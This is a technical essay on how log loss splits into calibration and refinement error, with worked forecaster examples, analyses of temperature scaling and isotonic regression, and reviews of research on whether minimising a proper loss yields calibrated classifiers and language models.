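Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* replaces Murphy's long derivation with a few lines of subtraction. Replacing each forecast with the observed frequency for that forecast value lowers the Brier score by exactly Murphy's reliability term. The same subtraction works for log loss, so recalibration offers a way to estimate the calibration part from data.

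Murphy's three-part form divides refinement error once more. If ȳ is the overall frequency of the event, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H(C)]=H(\bar y)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,\bar y)\bigr].$$

The first term, uncertainty, is the same for every model tested on the same population. The second, resolution, grows as the true frequencies differ more from the overall frequency. A forecaster who always predicts the overall frequency is calibrated but has no resolution. That forecaster's log loss is 0.693 if the event occurs half the time and 0.056 if it occurs once in a hundred cases, so log losses from different datasets can't be used to tell which model is better calibrated.

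For two models on the same population, the uncertainty term cancels, so the difference in log loss equals the difference in KL calibration error plus the difference in refinement error. The model with lower log loss has lower KL calibration error exactly when its advantage in refinement error is smaller than its advantage in log loss. If it has no advantage in refinement error, it must have lower KL calibration error.

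### Three forecasters on one task

Suppose an event occurs in half of all cases. Forecaster A always predicts 0.5. Forecaster B predicts 0.99 in half of the cases and 0.01 in the other half, and the favoured outcome occurs 90% of the time. Forecaster C favours the same outcome as B in every case but predicts 0.9 or 0.1. (The letter C on its own still stands for the true frequency.)

| Forecaster | Predictions | Log loss | KL calibration error | Refinement error | ECE |
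|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.144 | 0.325 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |

B's log loss is −0.9 ln 0.99 − 0.1 ln 0.01. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, which covers the one case in ten where B is confidently wrong. B still beats A by 0.224, because an advantage of 0.368 in refinement outweighs a disadvantage of 0.144 in calibration. Someone choosing between A and B by log-likelihood would therefore pick B, the only one of the three who is miscalibrated.

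Log loss correctly ranks B and forecaster C by calibration. Both divide the cases into the same two groups, so both have a refinement error of 0.325, and the 0.144 gap in their log loss equals B's KL calibration error.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, use an example with the same numbers as A and forecaster C. The input takes two values, for which the event has probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the model predicts 0.5 for both. They split refinement error into the uncertainty that remains given the full input, here 0.325, and the information lost when the model turns the input into a prediction, here 0.368. Recalibrating A cannot recover the lost information, because A gives every case the same prediction.

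The identity holds only if all cases in each group have the same prediction. If we put all of forecaster C's cases into one wide bin, the mean prediction and the event frequency are both 0.5. The calibration part is then 0 and the refinement part is 0.693, so their sum is more than twice the actual log loss of 0.325. Siegert describes the same mismatch for the Brier score. Averaging the predictions within a bin creates a new set of forecasts, and the binned parts add up to the score of those forecasts instead of the original ones.

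### When the two models have equal refinement

Forecasters B and C are an example of a general rule. Suppose we can compute each model's prediction from the other's, so that g(X) = h(f(X)) for an invertible function h. Then the model with the higher likelihood has the lower KL calibration error.

The proof takes three steps:

1. If two cases share a prediction under f, applying h gives them the same prediction under g. If they share a prediction under g, undoing h shows that they share one under f. The two models therefore sort the cases into the same groups.
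2. The true frequency C is the event's frequency within a group, so each case has the same C under both models. Refinement error is the average of H(C), so it is the same too.
3. Subtracting one model's identity from the other's cancels the refinement terms and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}(f)]-\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}(g)]=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,f(X))]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,g(X))].$$

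In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner prove this for proper scores in general. They conclude that such a score can rank any number of invertible recalibrations of one model by calibration, even though nobody can measure their calibration errors directly. In their tests on image classifiers, most estimates of how much recalibration improved calibration depended heavily on the size of the test set. With few test cases, recalibration even appeared to make calibration worse by some estimates. The improvement measured by the square root of the Brier score was stable across test set sizes.

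The function h doesn't have to keep the predictions in the same order. Models M and N from the binning example have log losses of 0.524 and 0.499 under any binning. Both separate group P from group Q, so both have a refinement error of 0.493. The whole difference of about 0.026 in log loss is therefore due to calibration. N is better calibrated, which was visible with the narrow bins but not with the wide bin.

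### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling satisfies the condition when we apply it to the full list of probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

$$g_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Raising each $g_i$ to the power T and rescaling again undoes this. The denominator above is the same for every label, so it cancels, leaving $p_i/\sum_j p_j=p_i$. With T = 2, for example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.523, 0.279, 0.198), and squaring and rescaling these numbers gives back the original probabilities.

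Any positive, finite temperature therefore leaves refinement error unchanged, so the temperature that minimises expected log loss also minimises KL calibration error among all temperatures. This justifies the procedure of Guo and colleagues, who chose the temperature by held-out log loss alone, better than their remark that log loss measures calibration "indirectly". Apart from sampling error, log loss ranks models that differ only in temperature in the same order as KL calibration error does.

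The guarantee covers the whole list of probabilities, but most papers report only top-label calibration. Calibration over the whole list can improve while top-label calibration gets worse, and vice versa. Suppose a model gives every case the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the three labels occur with frequencies 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The top label is perfectly calibrated, but the second label's probability is too high and the third's is too low.

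The best temperature here is about 1.45, which changes the prediction to (0.523, 0.325, 0.152). Log loss falls from 1.008 to 0.990 and KL calibration error from 0.058 to 0.040, but the top-label error rises from 0 to 0.077. A single temperature adjusts all three probabilities, and here the better estimate for the third label outweighs the worse estimates for the first two. A fall in log loss after temperature scaling therefore proves that the probabilities are better as a whole, but not that the top label's probability is better calibrated.

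### When one model merges the other's predictions

Many recalibration methods are not invertible. Isotonic regression and histogram binning give the same output to cases that had different predictions, so it is impossible to recover the original predictions from the output.

Suppose a method merges two groups with shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the merged cases and true frequencies $c_1$ and $c_2$. The merged group has frequency $w_1c_1+w_2c_2$. Because the graph of H bends downwards everywhere,

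$$H(w_1c_1+w_2c_2)\;\ge\;w_1H(c_1)+w_2H(c_2),$$

and the two sides are equal only if $c_1=c_2$. Merging therefore raises refinement error unless the groups had the same true frequency all along. Merging forecaster C's two groups into a single prediction of 0.5 produces A, and refinement error rises from 0.325 to 0.693.

A less extreme example resembles what happens in practice. A model makes four predictions, each for a quarter of the cases:

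| Prediction | True frequency |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 |

The model has a calibration error of 0.045 and a log loss of 0.459. Suppose both predictions above 0.5 are replaced by 0.775, the frequency of the event in those two groups combined, and both predictions below 0.5 by 0.225. The new model is perfectly calibrated and makes the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Its log loss is worse, at 0.533, because it no longer distinguishes a 95% chance from a 60% chance.

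Gruber and Buettner use a construction of this kind to argue that recalibration methods should be invertible, and that preserving accuracy is not enough. On a yes-or-no task, a method that returns only two values can have no calibration error and preserve accuracy, yet discard most of the information in the model's original predictions.

If g merges some of f's predictions, its refinement error is at least as high as f's. By the identity, if g still has lower log loss than f, its KL calibration error must be lower by at least the same amount. This applies to isotonic regression when it lowers expected log loss. When it raises log loss, as in the example above, calibration may have improved or worsened.

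Neither conclusion applies if the recalibration method uses any information besides the original prediction. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, recommend log loss and the Brier score over fixed-bin ECE for choosing between recalibration methods. Their own method clusters cases by features that the model has learned, then combines adjustments fitted to each cluster. It can give different recalibrated predictions to two cases with the same original prediction, so refinement can improve as well.

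Suppose forecaster A predicts 0.5 for every case, and the clusters separate cases with a frequency of 0.9 from cases with a frequency of 0.1. The method then turns A into forecaster C. Log loss falls by 0.368, and none of that comes from better calibration, because both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Lavi and colleagues found that their method preserved accuracy and AUC, a measure of how well the predictions rank cases. That makes a large gain in refinement less likely in their experiments, but neither measure fully captures refinement, so a fall in log loss could still come from refinement, calibration or both.

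### Models with no such relation

We can rarely convert the predictions of two separately trained networks into each other, and Bröcker could prove very little about pairs where we can't. Even if one forecaster's predictions contain all the information in the other's, either forecaster can score better when there is miscalibration.

For example, B's predictions contain more information than A's, since anyone who hears B's forecast can ignore it and say 0.5. If B predicted 0.999 and 0.001 instead of 0.99 and 0.01, its log loss would be 0.692, still slightly better than A's 0.693. At 0.9999 and 0.0001, it would be 0.921, much worse than A's. B's absolute calibration error would hardly change, rising from 0.090 to 0.099 and then to just under 0.100.

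Bröcker also suspected that the ranking of unrelated forecasters would depend on the scoring rule, and an example confirms this. Suppose a fourth forecaster knows the outcome for certain in 60% of cases and predicts 0.5 in the other 40%. This forecaster has a better log loss than forecaster C (0.277 against 0.325) but a worse Brier score (0.100 against 0.090). Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the rankings differ because of refinement. When two proper scores rank a pair of models differently, the cause therefore need not be calibration.

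### KL divergence and absolute error can disagree

Even with equal refinement, log loss ranks models by KL calibration error, while ECE uses absolute gaps. These need not agree. Take an event that occurs in 1% of cases, and compare two forecasters who each give the same number every time:

| Prediction | Absolute gap | KL calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.036 | 0.092 |
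| 0.03 | 0.0200 | 0.009 | 0.065 |

The first forecaster has half the absolute error of the second and about four times the KL calibration error. An approximation for small gaps explains the pattern:

$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p)\approx\frac{(p-c)^2}{2c(1-c)}.$$

The denominator shrinks as c approaches 0 or 1, so the same gap costs more for rare events. (A prediction of 0.0001 is too far from 0.01, in relative terms, for the approximation to be accurate, but the direction is right.)

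The better ranking depends on how the probabilities will be used. An insurer who prices policies at 0.0001 when the true frequency is 0.01 collects a hundredth of the expected claims, while one who uses 0.03 charges three times too much, so KL's ordering looks sensible for insurers. Someone who only needs to know how many percentage points of error to allow for will prefer the absolute gap.

The squared gap in the approximation causes a second kind of disagreement, which can occur in the middle of the range too. Let the true frequency be 0.5 for every prediction. One model predicts 0.6 throughout, so its absolute error is 0.10 and its KL calibration error is 0.020. Another predicts 0.5 in three quarters of the cases and 0.8 in the rest. Its absolute error is lower, at 0.075, but its KL calibration error is 0.056, because KL penalises one large gap more than several small ones. (Refinement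 error is 0.693 for both.)

### A bound on calibration error from log loss

KL divergence does limit how large the absolute gap can be. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

$$|p-c|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p)}.$$

For yes-or-no events, we can prove the inequality by comparing slopes. The derivative of KL(c‖p) with respect to p is (p − c)/(p(1 − p)), and the derivative of 2(p − c)² is 4(p − c). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, KL(c‖p) rises at least as fast as 2(p − c)² as p moves away from c in either direction. Both are zero at p = c, so KL(c‖p) is at least 2(p − c)² everywhere, which rearranges to the inequality.

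To extend this from one prediction to the population, note that an average gap is never larger than the square root of the average squared gap. Refinement error is never negative either, so KL calibration error is at most the log loss. Together these give

$$\text{ECE}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL calibration error}}{2}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\text{log loss}}{2}}.$$

Here ECE is the true calibration error with absolute distance. The bound also applies to binned ECE on the whole population, because binned ECE can't exceed the true error, and to top-label calibration error when there are many labels.

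The bound is usually loose. For forecaster B, whose error is 0.09, the KL version gives 0.27 and the log-loss version gives 0.48. For C, who has no calibration error, the log-loss version gives 0.40. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, we would need a log loss of 0.005, which is only possible on tasks where the outcome is almost never in doubt. Gruber and Buettner bound calibration errors by the corresponding scores in the same way, and show that under mild conditions the bound approaches the true error as accuracy approaches 100%.

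The Brier score gives a tighter limit. It is at least the average squared gap, so ECE is at most the square root of the Brier score, which is 0.31 for B. This limit is never looser than the log-loss one, because each case's Brier score is at most half its log loss. That follows from setting c = 1 in the inequality above, which gives (1 − p)² ≤ −½ ln p.

The absolute gap places no upper bound on the KL divergence. If a model gives probability 0 to an event that occurs once in a thousand cases, the gap is 0.001 but the KL divergence is infinite.

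### Comparing two models on held-out cases

The proofs concern expected log loss over a population, but we only have a sample. We should therefore test both models on the same held-out cases. Some cases are hard for every model, so with separate test sets, one model might look worse only because its set had more hard cases.

With shared cases, the comparison can work with differences. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities that the first and second model gave to the label that occurred in case i. The second model's advantage on that case is

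$$d_i=\ln q_i-\ln p_i,$$

and the average $\bar d$ over n cases is the difference between the two log losses. Its standard error, which measures how much $\bar d$ would vary from sample to sample, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n(d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

Suppose forecasters B and C make predictions for 200 cases, and the outcome they favour occurs in 180 of them. In those 180 cases, $d_i$ is ln(0.9/0.99) = −0.095, a small advantage for B. In the other 20, it is ln(0.1/0.01) = 2.303, a large advantage for C. The average is 0.144. The squared deviations add up to about 103.5. Dividing by 200 × 199 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.051. The range within two standard errors of the average is about 0.04 to 0.25, so the sample supports C.

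If we had treated the two log losses as independent, the standard error would have been 0.108 and the range would have included zero. Pairing reduces the standard error because both forecasters do badly on the same 20 cases, and subtracting one loss from the other removes most of that shared variation.

Scoring both models on the same cases helps more when the models are more alike, as recalibrations of one model usually are. Suppose a rival predicts 0.92 where forecaster C predicts 0.9, and 0.08 where C predicts 0.1. The expected difference in log loss is 0.0025. If both forecasters are scored on the same cases, it takes about 3,400 cases for this difference to equal two standard errors. If each has a separate test set, it takes about 600,000 cases per forecaster.

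The formula assumes that the cases are independent. A model's errors on ten scans of one patient, or on thousands of pixels from one photograph, tend to be correlated, and treating them as separate cases makes the standard error too small. Averaging $d_i$ within each patient or photograph first, and using those averages in the formula, fixes this when the groups are of similar size. A few confident mistakes can also dominate the result, as the 20 cases did above, and when there are only a handful of them, the two-standard-error range is rough. If one model is a recalibration of the other, the recalibration function must be fitted on different data, because a function fitted to the test cases will look better on them than it is.

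A prediction of zero can make log loss infinite, so *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) assumes a bounded loss for its proofs and suggests capping log loss at some maximum. This is convenient for a theoretical argument, but a capped log loss is no longer a proper scoring rule, so a wrong prediction can have a lower expected loss than the correct one. For example, with a cap of 5 and an event that occurs once in a thousand cases, the correct prediction of 0.001 has an average loss of 0.0060, while a prediction of 0 has an average loss of 0.0050.

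Changing the predictions and then computing ordinary log loss is safer. One way to change them is to raise every probability below 0.0001 to 0.0001 and lower the others so that the total stays 1. The identity then holds for the changed model. If several predictions on a yes-or-no task lie below the limit, the change merges them, and the conclusions about merging apply.

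## Proofs about when training for likelihood gives calibration

Researchers usually train classifiers by minimising log loss, and many expect this to make the model calibrated. According to an older version of the scikit-learn guide, logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default as it directly optimizes Log loss". Verma and colleagues describe the same expectation for proper losses in general.

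Expected log loss is lowest when a model predicts the true probability for every case, and such a model is calibrated. But training searches only a limited family of models, which rarely includes such a model. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that the best model in a family can be badly calibrated, and they prove which extra condition prevents this.

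### Logistic regression can be miscalibrated

With one input x, logistic regression predicts

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wx+b)}},$$

and training chooses the numbers w and b. The logit is wx + b, so it always changes at the same rate as x changes.

In the counterexample, half of the cases belong to class 0 and have x spread evenly from −3 to 1. The other half belong to class 1 and have x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The lowest expected log loss is at b = 0 and w ≈ 1.45, which gives these predictions for class 1:

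| x | Share of cases | True frequency | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 25% | 0 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 1 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

The model predicts a probability of 0.79 for class 1 at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5, and 0.83 at x = 1.1, where the true probability is 1. The average absolute error is 0.118.

A steeper curve would improve the predictions beyond x = 1 and worsen those between 0 and 1. The best compromise has a log loss of 0.424. Setting w = 0 gives the constant prediction 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but has a log loss of 0.693. The family therefore contains a calibrated model, but minimising log loss selects a miscalibrated one, because the gain in refinement (0.347) exceeds the loss in calibration (0.078).

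Training does guarantee something weaker than calibration. At the best w and b, a small change in either leaves the loss unchanged to first order, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y-f(X)]=0\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[(Y-f(X))\,X]=0.$$

Under the first equation, the average prediction equals the overall frequency of the event. Calibration requires the errors to average zero among cases given the same prediction. In the example the errors don't, but those for positive and negative x cancel in the first equation, and those on either side of x = 1 cancel in the second.

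The current scikit-learn guide more cautiously describes logistic regression as "more likely" to be calibrated. It mentions the first equation, which it calls the balance property, for models trained without a regularisation penalty. It also notes that the data in its illustration follow a linear mechanism that matches the model. If the true logit is linear in the inputs, the model family contains the true probabilities and the usual argument holds.

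### Calibrated predictions leave nothing to adjust

The logistic regression above would have a lower log loss if we replaced every prediction below 0.19 with 0, every prediction above 0.81 with 1, and the rest with 0.5. Błasiok and colleagues prove that applying some function to a model's predictions can lower its expected loss exactly when the model is not perfectly calibrated. This holds for any strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only at the true probability.

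The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose the model is calibrated, and take all the cases with prediction v. The event occurs in a fraction v of them, so v is the single prediction with the lowest average loss for this group. Replacing v with anything else can't help. This holds for every v, so it holds for the whole population.
2. Suppose the model is not calibrated. Replace each prediction with C, the true frequency given that prediction. The average loss falls in every group where the two differ and stays the same in the others.

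Recalibrating a model's predictions can reduce its expected log loss by at most the KL calibration error. This follows from the calibration–refinement identity. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a closely related result for squared loss in 1998.

The theorem doesn't require the model to be close to the true probabilities. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases into groups called leaves and gives each leaf one prediction. Changing these predictions produces another tree of the same shape, so a tree whose predictions minimise the loss is calibrated on the population used for the minimisation, however poorly it separates the cases.

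### Smooth calibration error

A neural network can't easily compute every function of its own predictions, especially one with jumps. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only adjustments that vary slowly. They measure calibration by the smooth calibration error, in which the functions w also vary slowly, with values and slopes between −1 and 1. This error is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model.

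*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler proof that smooth error is within a factor of two of the lower distance to calibration. That distance is the smallest average change in the predictions that could make the model calibrated, if we know only the predictions and the outcomes.

Model M from the binning example, whose smooth error is 0.005, shows what "could" means here. It predicts 0.25 for group P and 0.15 for group Q, but the true frequencies are 0.15 for P and 0.25 for Q. Swapping the predictions of ten P cases without the event and ten Q cases with it would make M calibrated, and would change predictions by an average of 0.01 over all 200 cases. But we could only make that swap if we could tell from the inputs which cases to choose. If we can tell only the group, the nearest calibrated model predicts 0.20 for everyone,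 and the average change is 0.05.

### Bounds for log loss

For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues adjust the logit t instead of the probability. They allow any adjustment that replaces t with t + η(t), where η stays between −4 and 4 and has a slope between −1 and 1. The post-processing gap is the most that such an adjustment can lower expected log loss.

The matching calibration error, s, is the largest average of w(t)(Y − f(X)) over functions w of the logit t with values between −1 and 1 and slope between −1/4 and 1/4. Probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the logit, so every function allowed in the ordinary smooth error is also allowed here. The ordinary smooth error is therefore at most s.

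The main result for log loss is

$$2s^2\;\le\;\text{gap}\;\le\;4s.$$

Both bounds follow from the slope and curvature of log loss as a function of the logit. The slope is f − y, and the curvature is f(1 − f), which lies between 0 and 1/4.

1. Because the curve bends upwards, an adjustment η lowers the average loss by at most the average of η(t)(Y − f(X)). Dividing η by 4 gives one of the functions allowed in s, so this average is at most 4s.
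2. For the lower bound, take the function w that attains s and use the adjustment η = 4s·w. The slope of the loss contributes a fall of 4s × s = 4s². The curvature takes back at most (4s)²/8 = 2s². At least 2s² remains.

Suppose no allowed adjustment can lower a model's log loss by more than 0.005. Then 2s² is at most 0.005, so s is at most 0.05, and so is the ordinary smooth error. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the largest possible reduction in log loss would have to be no more than 0.0002. The result is less precise in the other direction, since for a model with s = 0.05 the largest possible reduction could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.2.

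For the logistic regression above, s is about 0.018, so the gap must lie between 0.0006 and 0.071. The actual gap is about 0.042. The best allowed adjustment sets logits between about −0.9 and 0.9 to zero and doubles the rate at which they grow outside that range.

### Why the adjustments act on logits

New layers in a network usually go before the step that turns logits into probabilities, so adjusting the logit resembles what a slightly deeper network could do.

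There is also a mathematical reason, which is that no bound like 4s could hold if we could adjust probabilities directly. Suppose an event has frequency 0.1 in one group and 0.9 in another, equally common group, and a model predicts ε for the first and 1 − ε for the second. As ε shrinks towards zero, the ordinary smooth error approaches 0.05, but log loss grows without limit. Moving the predictions by 0.1 would remove nearly all of that loss, so the possible gain would be unlimited while the smooth error stayed small.

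Each adjustment can move a prediction by at most 4 on the logit scale. With ε = 0.000001, the log loss is 1.382, and the best allowed adjustment lowers it by 0.400. Since s is 0.100, this gain almost exactly equals the upper bound. Perfect recalibration would lower the loss by 1.057, so the gain from the best allowed adjustment can be much smaller than the KL calibration error.

### Low loss and little left to gain

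These bounds depend on how much further an adjustment could lower the loss, not on the level of the loss. In the counterexample, the logistic regression has a lower log loss than the constant prediction (0.424 versus 0.693) but a larger gap (0.042 versus zero).

Trying one kind of adjustment is also not enough. Temperature scaling can't improve the logistic regression, because dividing the logits by a temperature is the same as changing w, which already has its best value. Platt scaling also changes b, but b has its best value too. Someone who tried only these two methods would find no gain and might conclude that the model was calibrated, although its average error is 0.118.

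A small gap doesn't guarantee a small value for every calibration measure either. In the earlier example with predictions of 0.499 and 0.501, the smooth error is tiny and an allowed adjustment lowers log loss by only about 0.002, but a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5 would lower it from 0.691 to zero. Gopalan and colleagues give examples in which the smooth error is arbitrarily small, but such a function lowers a bounded proper loss from 1 to 0. They prove that adding random noise to the predictions limits how much adjusting similarly noisy predictions could lower the loss, but the proof covers only bounded losses, and log loss is unbounded.

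Whether training can be expected to achieve the reductions in loss available from slowly varying adjustments depends on the family of models. Logistic regression can miss some of them because it can't adjust its own logit nonlinearly. Błasiok and colleagues prove a positive result for squared loss when the family contains every slowly varying adjustment of each of its members. Suppose training minimises squared loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, and an adjustment adds at most 1 to that complexity. If an adjustment lowered the loss by more than λ, it would also lower the total, so the original model could not have been the minimum. The remaining gain from adjustment is therefore at most λ. For squared loss, the smooth error is at most the square root of this gain, so λ = 0.01 guarantees a smooth error of at most 0.1.

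### From the population to training data

Błasiok and colleagues assume that training minimises the expected loss over the whole population. With a finite training set, a model can have no room to reduce its loss on the training cases but a lot of room on new cases.

For example, when two labels are equally common, a network might give its favoured label a probability of 0.999 and be right in every training case but in only 90% of new ones. On the training data, its log loss and s are both about 0.001. On new data, its log loss is 0.692 and s is 0.099, and an allowed adjustment can lower the loss to 0.344. The post-processing gap therefore has to be measured on held-out cases.

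In *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, Futami and Nitanda (2025) prove that the smooth error on the population is at most the smooth error on the training data plus a term that grows with the flexibility of the model family and shrinks as the training set grows. They apply the result to two-layer neural networks and to gradient-boosted trees, which add small decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. For boosted trees, they prove that the smooth error on the training data falls as the number of trees increases, under certain conditions.

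Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study a penalty on the squared size of the model's parameters, which is a common form of regularisation. They consider kernel methods, which base predictions on a case's similarity to the training cases. Most of the families of kernel models they examined do not contain every slowly varying adjustment of their members. One exception is the family with a single input and the Laplace kernel as its similarity function. This family suits recalibration, where the only input is the original prediction.

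They also prove a bound for squared loss that doesn't need this condition, but it is very loose. With a million training cases, similarities of at most 1 and the most favourable penalty, it guarantees at 95% confidence only that the smooth error is below about 0.38. In their simulations, which are more informative, smooth error was high when the penalty was very weak, because the model overfitted, and rose again when the penalty was too strong. With log loss and an extremely strong penalty, however, smooth error fell towards zero, because the model predicted the overall frequency for every case.

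### The conjecture about large networks

Błasiok and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why many large networks are well calibrated without recalibration. If such a network were poorly calibrated, applying a simple function to its logit would lower its test loss. A few extra layers could compute that function, so either the training algorithm would already have made the improvement or the developers would have made it by adding layers. They call the version of this argument about the training algorithm "informal and speculative", and they have no proof that ordinary training makes all such improvements.

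They also use the difference between training and test loss to explain why older image classifiers were often overconfident. Those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so a low training loss was weak evidence of a low test loss. Networks trained on very large datasets have less opportunity to memorise individual cases.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, proves part of what the conjecture needs. For most n, the network with the lowest squared loss among all networks of size n is approximately calibrated, even within subgroups that a smaller network of size k can identify. This is because the lowest possible loss lies between 0 and 1 and can only fall as n grows, so there are few sizes at which slightly larger networks do much better. For k = 10 and an error limit of 0.1, the guarantee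 covers all but at most 1,200 sizes. But it applies only to the best network of each size, which ordinary training may not find.

Later experiments give the conjecture mixed support. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended it to language models. The extended version predicts that a model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. They tested this on school mathematics problems with five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and three styles of answer. Calibration was better where a small trained add-on could predict that distribution more accurately. This fits the proposed mechanism, but a correlation across 15 combinations of size and style doesn't show that the mechanism caused the calibration.

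Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the contrast with image classifiers to when training stops. Developers of language models usually stop before test loss rises, whereas developers of classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves. But stopping at the lowest loss may not be enough to calibrate a model. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues tracked the calibration error and refinement error that make up the validation loss of an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. The two errors were lowest at different times, so the network with the lowest total loss still had some calibration error, which temperature scaling could reduce.

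Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a larger unused gain in a more recent image classifier, ConvNeXt. It classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly but was underconfident, with a binned ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. An older model, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate at 81.8% but had a lower ECE before scaling, 0.038. ConvNeXt's result contradicts the idea that developers of leading networks leave no easy gains, since temperature scaling is one of the simplest adjustments available. It is weaker evidence against the claim about minimising log loss, because Hekler and colleagues chose recent models whose training also used extensive regularisation.

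## Experiments in which likelihood and calibration error disagree

If refinement error stays the same, a fall in expected log loss is a fall in KL calibration error. Binned ECE can still rise, because it usually covers only the top label, measures absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, and is estimated from a finite sample. So a possible change in refinement is the first thing to check when an experiment shows log loss and binned ECE moving in opposite directions.

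### One confidence for every image

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested a recalibration method designed to be useless. They measured the accuracy of a vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet images and found it was about 0.85. For each of 40,000 other images, they assigned that value as the probability of the model's top choice and divided the rest equally among the other 999 labels. This didn't change the top choices, so accuracy stayed the same.

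They compared this with three ordinary recalibration methods, using 15 bins:

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE, equal-width bins | ECE, equal-count bins | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14% | 9.42% | 9.44% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 5.46% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 5.06% | 11.97% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 4.53% | 8.13% | infinite | 0.241 |
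| Average accuracy for all | 85.14% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The useless method has by far the lowest ECE, but it more than doubles the log loss. Its low ECE is genuine. All 40,000 images have the same confidence, so ECE is the difference between the accuracies on the two sets of images. That difference has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points from chance alone.

Refinement did change. Images with the same top choice now have identical predictions, so at most 1,000 different lists of probabilities remain, and merging of this kind almost always raises refinement error. But lost refinement doesn't explain all of the increase in log loss. We can reproduce the 1.447 from the accuracy alone:

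$$-0.8514\ln 0.8514-0.1486\ln\frac{0.1486}{999}=1.447.$$

Of this, 0.1486 × ln 999 = 1.026 comes from dividing the remaining probability equally among 999 labels. When a classifier wrongly answers "husky", the image is much more likely to show a malamute than a teapot, so the equal split is badly miscalibrated for the labels below the top one. Top-label ECE does not measure calibration on those labels. Calibration over the full list therefore very probably got worse while top-label calibration became almost perfect.

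The equal split adds less to log loss when there are fewer labels. For a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, the same replacement raised log loss from 0.292 to 0.385, and the split among the nine other labels accounts for 0.144 of the 0.385. In all six combinations of model and dataset that Chidambaram and Ge tried, the replacement gave the lowest ECE but raised log loss, while temperature scaling improved both.

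Computing the likelihood for the top choice alone would hide such problems. Chidambaram and Ge describe a classifier that is always wrong but gives its top choice only slightly more probability than the other labels. With 1,000 labels and a top probability of 0.002, its log loss on whether the top choice is right is 0.002, which looks excellent, but its log loss over the full list of labels is about 6.9.

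### Zero probabilities

The infinite values in the table come from a different weakness of log loss. Guo and colleagues describe the usual way to apply histogram binning or isotonic regression to many labels, which is to fit a separate function for each label and rescale the results. With 10,000 images and 1,000 labels, each label has only about ten images. If no image in a bin has the label, histogram binning gives that bin a probability of 0, and a single test image with that label in that bin makes the log loss infinite. We can't use an infinite log loss to determine how large the calibration error is or which of the two methods is better.

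One remedy is to raise very small probabilities to a fixed minimum, but this can merge predictions. Mixing in a small amount of the uniform distribution avoids that. With K labels, each probability p becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 labels, every label gets a probability of at least 0.00001, so the loss on any image is at most about 11.5. Mixing raises the loss on an image by at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. We can recover the original probabilities from the mixed ones, so refinement error doesn't change.

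Another remedy is to adjust the frequencies when fitting the bins. Suppose none of the 40 images in a bin is a husky. If we add one imaginary image that counts as 0.001 of a husky, matching the label's overall frequency, the bin returns 0.001/41, or about 0.00002, instead of 0.

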